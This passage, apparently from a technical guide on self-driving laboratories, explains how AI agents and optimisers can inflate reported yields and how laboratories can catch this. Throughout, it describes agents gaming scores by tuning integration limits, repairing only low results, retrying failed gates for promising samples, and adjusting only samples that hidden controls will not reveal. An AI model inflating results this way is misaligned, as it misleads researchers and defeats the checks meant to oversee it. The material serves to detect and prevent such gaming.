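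Dim samples need longer exposures to reach the same precision as bright ones. A simple rule is to expose each sample until the detector has counted N photons, then estimate its brightness as N divided by the exposure time. If photon noise is the only noise, this estimate averages N / (N − 1) times the true brightness. That is 0.01% too high for 10,000 photons but 11% too high for 10, so the rule is harmless only when N is large.

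Repeating a measurement biases the results when the decision to repeat depends on whether the first reading is welcome. Suppose an agent accepts any reading above the true value, but takes a second reading when the first is below it and averages the two. Averaging is good practice, but doing it only for low readings raises the average result by 0.2 standard deviations, or 1% if the assay's standard deviation is 5%. Averaging two readings for every sample removes this bias.

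**Correcting a faulty integration that lowered the yield.** Restoring a part of the product peak that the software cut off is a correction, and rejecting it just because the score rose would be wrong. But the agent can bias the results if it checks only some of the traces. Suppose the software misplaces the limits in one trace out of five, and half of these errors make the yield read 10 points too low and half 10 points too high. If the agent inspects only disappointing results and repairs every low error, the average yield ends up one point too high, although every repair was right. The highest-scoring sample is then quite likely to be one whose trace nobody checked. To avoid this, the agent needs to look for the same fault in every trace, including those with excellent yields.

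### The dispute over manual integration

Drug regulators have faced this problem for years with analysts who set integration limits by hand. According to Blanc and colleagues, World Health Organization (WHO) guidance allows manual integration only in exceptional cases, with adequate records and authorisation. Inspectors have sometimes classed manual integration as data manipulation. The concern is that an analyst who can move a limit freely can move it until a batch passes.

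Blanc and colleagues argue that the guidance assumes symmetrical, fully separated peaks on a steady baseline. Electrophoresis often produces none of these. Its peaks also arrive at slightly different times in each run, so integration events programmed for fixed times can miss them. Blanc and colleagues reject the idea that automatic integration is inherently objective, because a person chooses the parameters that determine its results. In their view, correct manual integration serves patients better than incorrect automatic integration. A technical report from the Parenteral Drug Association (PDA), an industry body, also accepts manual integration for problems such as interfering substances, poor separation or limited software.

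The two positions differ mainly over how often an exception will be needed. Like the WHO, Blanc and colleagues prefer automatic integration, want to keep manual work to a minimum, and advise laboratories with persistent difficulties to consider improving the separation. Blanc works for the drug maker Eli Lilly, and companies like it have a practical interest in keeping manual integration available.

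In the electrophoresis study by Krompholz and colleagues, integration limits set by hand under agreed rules gave steadier peak areas than one program's automatic limits, but individual experts disagreed widely about small peaks. Manual integration can therefore be the better method when analysts share strict rules, but without such rules it can leave them a lot of freedom in where they set the limits.

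AI agents make it harder to distinguish manual integration from automatic integration. The PDA defines manual integration as a person adjusting a peak by modifying the baseline in the software. An agent is not a person, and it can get the same effect without drawing a baseline, by changing the slope limit for one sample until the edge of the peak falls in the desired place. A laboratory that restricts manual integration should therefore restrict any change specific to one sample, whether a person or an agent makes it.

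### Whether intent matters

Inflation as defined here doesn't depend on intent. The yield is equally false whether an analyst wanted to deceive, misread a procedure or let an optimiser search the settings. In the optical experiments by Xu and colleagues, false gains occurred even under neutral instructions, though they were more common under an explicit instruction to put the score first.

Intent matters for blame and for how widely an auditor has to look. An analyst who misunderstands a slope limit will probably make the same mistake wherever that limit applies, and training may correct it. An analyst who wants batches to pass may use a different trick for each method, so the auditor has to check them all.

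The reason for a choice can matter even when the result is right. Suppose an analyst tries four ways of splitting two peaks and stops at the fourth because it is the first that lets the batch pass. That way may happen to be the most accurate, making the reported number sound, but the same habit will produce false passes in other batches.

For an AI agent, a useful substitute for intent is whether it would have chosen the same setting if that setting had lowered the score. A laboratory can test this by giving two copies of the agent the same traces and telling one to find the highest defensible yield and the other the lowest. If the copies report 86% and 74%, the agent's choices can shift the reported yield by 12 points depending on its goal. A small gap would show only that these instructions made little difference, since both copies could share the same error.

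## Laboratory safeguards and what each one misses

If an agent pursuing its goal can shift a reported yield by 12 points, the most direct remedy is to stop it from changing the settings. Laboratories that can't do this, or don't fully trust their own method, have other ways to catch an inflated result.

### Taking the settings away from the optimiser

Under separation of permissions, the optimiser chooses the sample conditions x, while a frozen method sets the acquisition settings a and processing settings q. The optimiser's account can submit a recipe and read a score but can't write to the method file. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), which advises drug manufacturers, recommends technical limits of this kind where possible, and system administrators who are independent of the people responsible for the records. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) also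 calls for administrators with no conflict of interest in the data. An agent with a stake in the score therefore shouldn't have administrator access.

Freezing every relevant setting stops an optimiser from tuning settings for each sample or keeping the best of many analyses. If even one setting stays adjustable, such as the injection volume, the optimiser can still use it to inflate the result. It can also search for sample conditions under which the frozen method gives too high a reading. In the chromatography example, complete conversion gives 940 mAU·s, so an additive that leaves the column with the product and contributes 94 mAU·s raises the measured yield by 10 points. This misleads the search as much as inflation does, although it falls outside the definition used here because no setting has changed.

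A frozen method gives poor data on samples outside its validated range. A slope limit that suits strong peaks can exclude more than half of a weak one, so the method may hide the first sign of a new reaction.

A laboratory can instead have a separate process adjust the settings without access to the score. This is difficult because a program needs the peak data to place integration limits, and the peak largely determines the yield. Withholding the purpose of the experiment helps, because a program that isn't told whether the laboratory wants a large or small peak has no basis for favouring either.

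Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, describe language-model agents that are partly separated from the X-ray microscopes they run. The agents work through a fixed set of tools, which can enforce limits outside the model. The microscopes are made by Zeiss, where Johnson and Abshire work. In one test, the agent had to find the exposure that gave about 5,000 counts in the sample region, which was 5 seconds, give or take 0.25. A fixed target like this leaves little room to inflate the score by tuning settings, unless the score is brightness itself.

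The same agent wrote its own code to count pores wider than 1 millimetre in a plastic part, and this was the least reliable step across three repeats. If a laboratory rewarded parts with few pores, that code would compute the score, so restricting the exposure alone would achieve little. Johnson and Abshire recommend moving repeated calculations into tested, fixed tools. Instrument limits, such as those in the Model Hardware Standard, can also help if somebody sets them for valid measurement as well as safety.

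### Controls the optimiser can't recognise

A laboratory can hide materials with known answers among the samples in each batch. Suppose a change of settings makes a true yield of 40% read as 55%, either by multiplying the signal by 1.375 or by adding 15 points of background. The table shows the readings for a blank, a known control, and a portion of the sample to which a chemist has added enough product to raise a correct reading by 20 points.

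| Material | True value | Reading if the settings multiply | Reading if the settings add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Known control | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Sample with added product | 60% | 82.5% | 75% |

The known control detects both errors. If its readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a reading of 55% is more than seven standard deviations too high. The blank detects only the added background, and the spiked sample only the multiplied signal, which gives a recovery of 27.5 / 20, or 138%. Unlike a clean control, though, the spiked sample contains the same by-products as the real sample.

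Controls can still miss small errors. With a standard deviation of 2 points, one control can reliably detect an error of about 6 points, and the average of four can detect one of about 3 points.

The check can miss settings that an agent chooses sample by sample. Suppose a plate of 96 samples includes four hidden controls, and an agent gives special settings to five of the samples. If it picks the five at random, it has about an 80% chance of missing all the controls. Over ten plates, that chance falls to about 11%. But an agent is more likely to adjust promising samples, say those above 70%, and then controls at 40% will never get the special settings. The laboratory would record 40% for every control and conclude that the method was sound.

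The laboratory can close this gap by including controls whose yields are close to the best found so far, so that they attract the same attention, or by applying every setting used on any sample to a control. For processing settings, the second method means reanalysing the control's stored trace, which takes about a second and would give 55% in the example. For acquisition settings, it means measuring the control again. Neither method exposes a setting that exploits something only the sample contains, such as a by-product that overlaps the product peak.

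Disguising test samples matters because people treat known tests differently. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent the same test samples to up to 42 certified clinical laboratories both openly and disguised as routine patient blood. The results were unacceptable for 17.7% of the disguised samples but only 4.5% of the open ones. Seven of the 22 laboratories in the first phase failed on the disguised samples but passed on the open ones. The researchers infer that about 60% of laboratories take extra care with samples they know to be tests, but consider most of the differences clinically insignificant.

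It is hard to hide a control from an agent that designed the batch, because the agent has a list of the conditions it requested. The laboratory can present the control as a repeat of an earlier sample, but it must then keep the control's score out of the optimiser's model, or the model will include a false yield for those conditions. It is easier to have a separate program handle the measurement, with the vials identified to it only by code. Four controls also take up about 4% of a 96-well plate, and a laboratory making a new compound may have no pure product to prepare them from.

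Testing an agent once, before it starts work, is not a good substitute for controls in every batch. Johnson and Abshire recorded 1,949 test runs with 105 versions of their system. A statistical model trained on these runs predicted moderately well how a new version would do on familiar tasks, but barely better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

### Audit trails and re-analysis

An audit trail is a time-stamped log that the computer writes automatically and users can't edit unnoticed. For a chromatography run, FDA says it should include the user's name, the date and time, the integration parameters, and the details of any reprocessing, with a reason. WHO asks laboratories to record every version of a processing method, so that someone else can reconstruct all the processing later. The trail should be on from installation and should record any attempt to switch it off.

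Besides every reprocessed result, FDA expects a drug maker to keep:

- the original electronic record, because a printout may leave out contaminants
- results that it has invalidated, together with the investigation that justifies this
- aborted and incomplete injections, which it should also investigate

FDA guidance recommends saving data after each injection or processing step, not at the end of a series. Otherwise, an optimiser could try twenty integration windows in memory and save only the best. FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating tests until one passes. The guidance is advisory, but the regulations it cites bind drug manufacturers. University laboratories developing new reactions generally fall outside both.

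Wakabayashi and Otsuka similarly recommend that self-driving laboratories keep each score linked to the conditions the robots actually used, the raw measurements, the analysis procedure and the state of the instrument.

These records don't show whether a change was right. Blanc and colleagues point out that neither the FDA nor the WHO guidance defines acceptable integration, so the reviewer has to decide what is acceptable. An agent that reanalyses a trace a thousand times can log a plausible reason each time. At a minute per entry, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to read them all.

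Counting how many of an agent's adjustments raise the score can help a reviewer decide where to look. If the agent adjusts settings for reasons unrelated to the score, perhaps half of the adjustments should raise it. By chance, at least 18 out of 20 would do so only about once in 5,000 cases. An agent with that record may still be innocent, because repairing a fault that always cuts off part of the peak would produce the same pattern. Blanc and colleagues suggest tracking how often a laboratory integrates manually, which would similarly guide a reviewer.

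Re-analysis is a stronger test, in which the laboratory reprocesses its ten best results and ten randomly chosen ones with a single fixed method. If the best fall from an average of 82% to 71% while the random ones move only from 46% to 45%, the original settings favoured the best results. If both groups fall by a similar amount, the fixed method probably gives lower values in general. Re-analysis can't undo clipping or a short NMR repetition time.

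Storage costs little, since a 30-minute chromatogram with ten 8-byte readings per second takes up 144 kilobytes. Most of the expense is the reviewer's time.

### A second measurement on a different principle

An optimiser can inflate a chromatographic yield by changing the integration window, but this does not change the weight of the purified product. Suppose complete conversion would give 250 milligrams of product and chromatography gives a yield of 55%, or 137.5 milligrams. A chemist purifies the product, confirms that it is pure and dry, and weighs 95 milligrams, or 38%. The 55% can be right only if purification lost 31% of the product. The chemist can check whether purification loses that much by putting a weighed amount of pure product through the same steps.

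Weighing the product requires enough material. One millilitre of the 0.80 mM solution from the chromatography example contains only 0.2 milligrams of a product with a molar mass of 250 grams per mole. The laboratory would have to repeat the reaction on a larger scale, where the true yield may differ because the mixture heats and stirs differently.

NMR needs less material. It also doesn't depend on how strongly the product absorbs ultraviolet light, so it can reveal a badly chosen detection wavelength. But NMR has settings that can inflate its results too, and an agent that controls both instruments may inflate both results. Agreement between the instruments also doesn't rule out an error before measurement. If solvent evaporates from the vial and the laboratory doesn't correct for it, both methods will give too high a concentration.

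Measuring a compound with a second instrument could help identify it, but deciding whether it is new also requires a search of earlier work. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes solid materials, once claimed 43 new ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that, after a correction in *Nature*, A-Lab's results should count as target compounds made under corrected criteria for identifying structures, not as a settled discovery of 43 new materials. It calls for checks of identity and novelty as well as independent replication.

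### Reporting every defensible result

A laboratory can list all the defensible settings in advance, apply each to every sample, and report all the results. This invented example compares two reactions under the four ways of splitting overlapping peaks.

| Way of splitting the peaks | Yield of reaction A | Yield of reaction B |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular drop | 60% | 56% |
| Exponential skim | 57% | 52% |
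| Tangent skim | 54% | 50% |
| Valley to valley | 52% | 47% |

The ranges overlap, so an agent could put B ahead by using a perpendicular drop for B and valley to valley for A. But A scores 4 or 5 points higher under every method, so the ranking holds as long as both reactions are processed the same way. If the order had changed between methods, the laboratory would have learned that the data can't separate the two reactions.

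An optimiser needs a single number, so the laboratory can give it the lowest of the four results. The optimiser then cannot raise its score by choosing among the settings. But this score penalises weak or poorly separated peaks, whose results vary most between settings, so the search may overlook a promising reaction that is merely hard to measure.

The range depends on which settings are on the list. In the trace that Blanc and colleagues integrated in four ways, only the perpendicular drop put the impurity above its true share, so a list without that method would have given a range that missed the true value. An agent that writes the list can therefore bias the result while appearing thorough. The range also misses any error common to all the settings, such as saturation. The main burden is extra instrument time if the list includes acquisition settings.

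### Gates that reject poor data

A quality gate checks the raw data before the optimiser receives the score. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (2024) describes an early example that Harris, Vasudevan and Liu built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The software uses the usual model to predict the score and a second model to predict the quality of the data under untried conditions. It avoids conditions where the predicted quality is too low.

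They first tested this on simulated spectra that became very noisy over part of the range of conditions. The software measured quality by comparing each spectrum with a clean reference. After 50 steps, ordinary optimisation had taken many measurements in the noisy region, while the version with the gate had learned to avoid it. In a second simulation, the software distorted some spectra in ways that a fixed measure might not account for. A person graded the spectra from 1 to 10 after every nine steps, and the second model located the distorted region almost exactly.

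Harris and colleagues also replayed data from an earlier experiment that grew thin films with a laser. The gated search mapped film quality across growth conditions better than random sampling, and ordinary optimisation aimed at the most uncertain conditions did worst. The replay used a model fitted to the earlier results, so it did not test the gate on new films.

The gate protects against noise and unexpected shapes, but an inflated measurement can still look excellent. An optimiser that controlled smoothing could probably get noisy spectra past the gate, because smoothing makes them look more like the clean reference. A strict gate can also reject a real discovery that doesn't resemble the reference, which is one reason Harris and colleagues allow for human grading.

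*La Agente Óptima* (2026) shows how retries can weaken a gate. In it, a language-model agent runs a self-driving laboratory and passes a result to the optimiser only if a peak is narrow enough. One set of conditions failed twice, with peak widths of 0.2782 and then 0.2152 parts per million (ppm). The operator asked for another try, and the agent agreed, noting that the last attempt had only slightly exceeded the limit and that the two yield estimates were consistent.

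Nothing suggests that this retry inflated a yield, and the agent planned to stop if the retry failed. But the yield had become one of the agent's reasons for trying again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, a condition allowed one attempt reaches the optimiser 50% of the time, while a condition allowed three reaches it 87.5% of the time. Giving extra attempts only to promising yields would therefore bias the data, even if every accepted reading were accurate. The laboratory can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and hiding the yield until a measurement passes.

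Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend recording why each result was invalid, because a communication error may require a new measurement but isn't evidence of poor material. The residuals in OPERA's simulated optics experiments provide more information than a pass/fail gate.

### A minimum for a small laboratory

A laboratory with one or two instruments and no quality department could start with five measures:

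1. Remove the optimiser's permission to change acquisition and processing settings, including analysis code. This blocks the cheapest route to a false gain and may take only an afternoon to set up.
2. Save every raw trace automatically, with its settings and all reprocessed results. Nobody can recover a trace that the laboratory never stored.
3. Include a blank and a known control in each batch under coded names, with the control close to the current best yield. They can reveal errors in the frozen method, which the restrictions on the optimiser leave in place.
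4. Flag every reading near the detector's maximum. The check needs only a line or two of code, and the laboratory can measure the sample again while it still has some.
5. Before announcing or building on a winning result, make the sample again and measure it by a second method that the optimiser doesn't control. This is too slow for every sample but affordable for the few that matter.

A laboratory can wait to report results across settings until two results are close enough that the choice of setting could reverse their order. A learned quality gate like the one at Oak Ridge is probably worth the effort only when bad data regularly waste the laboratory's time.
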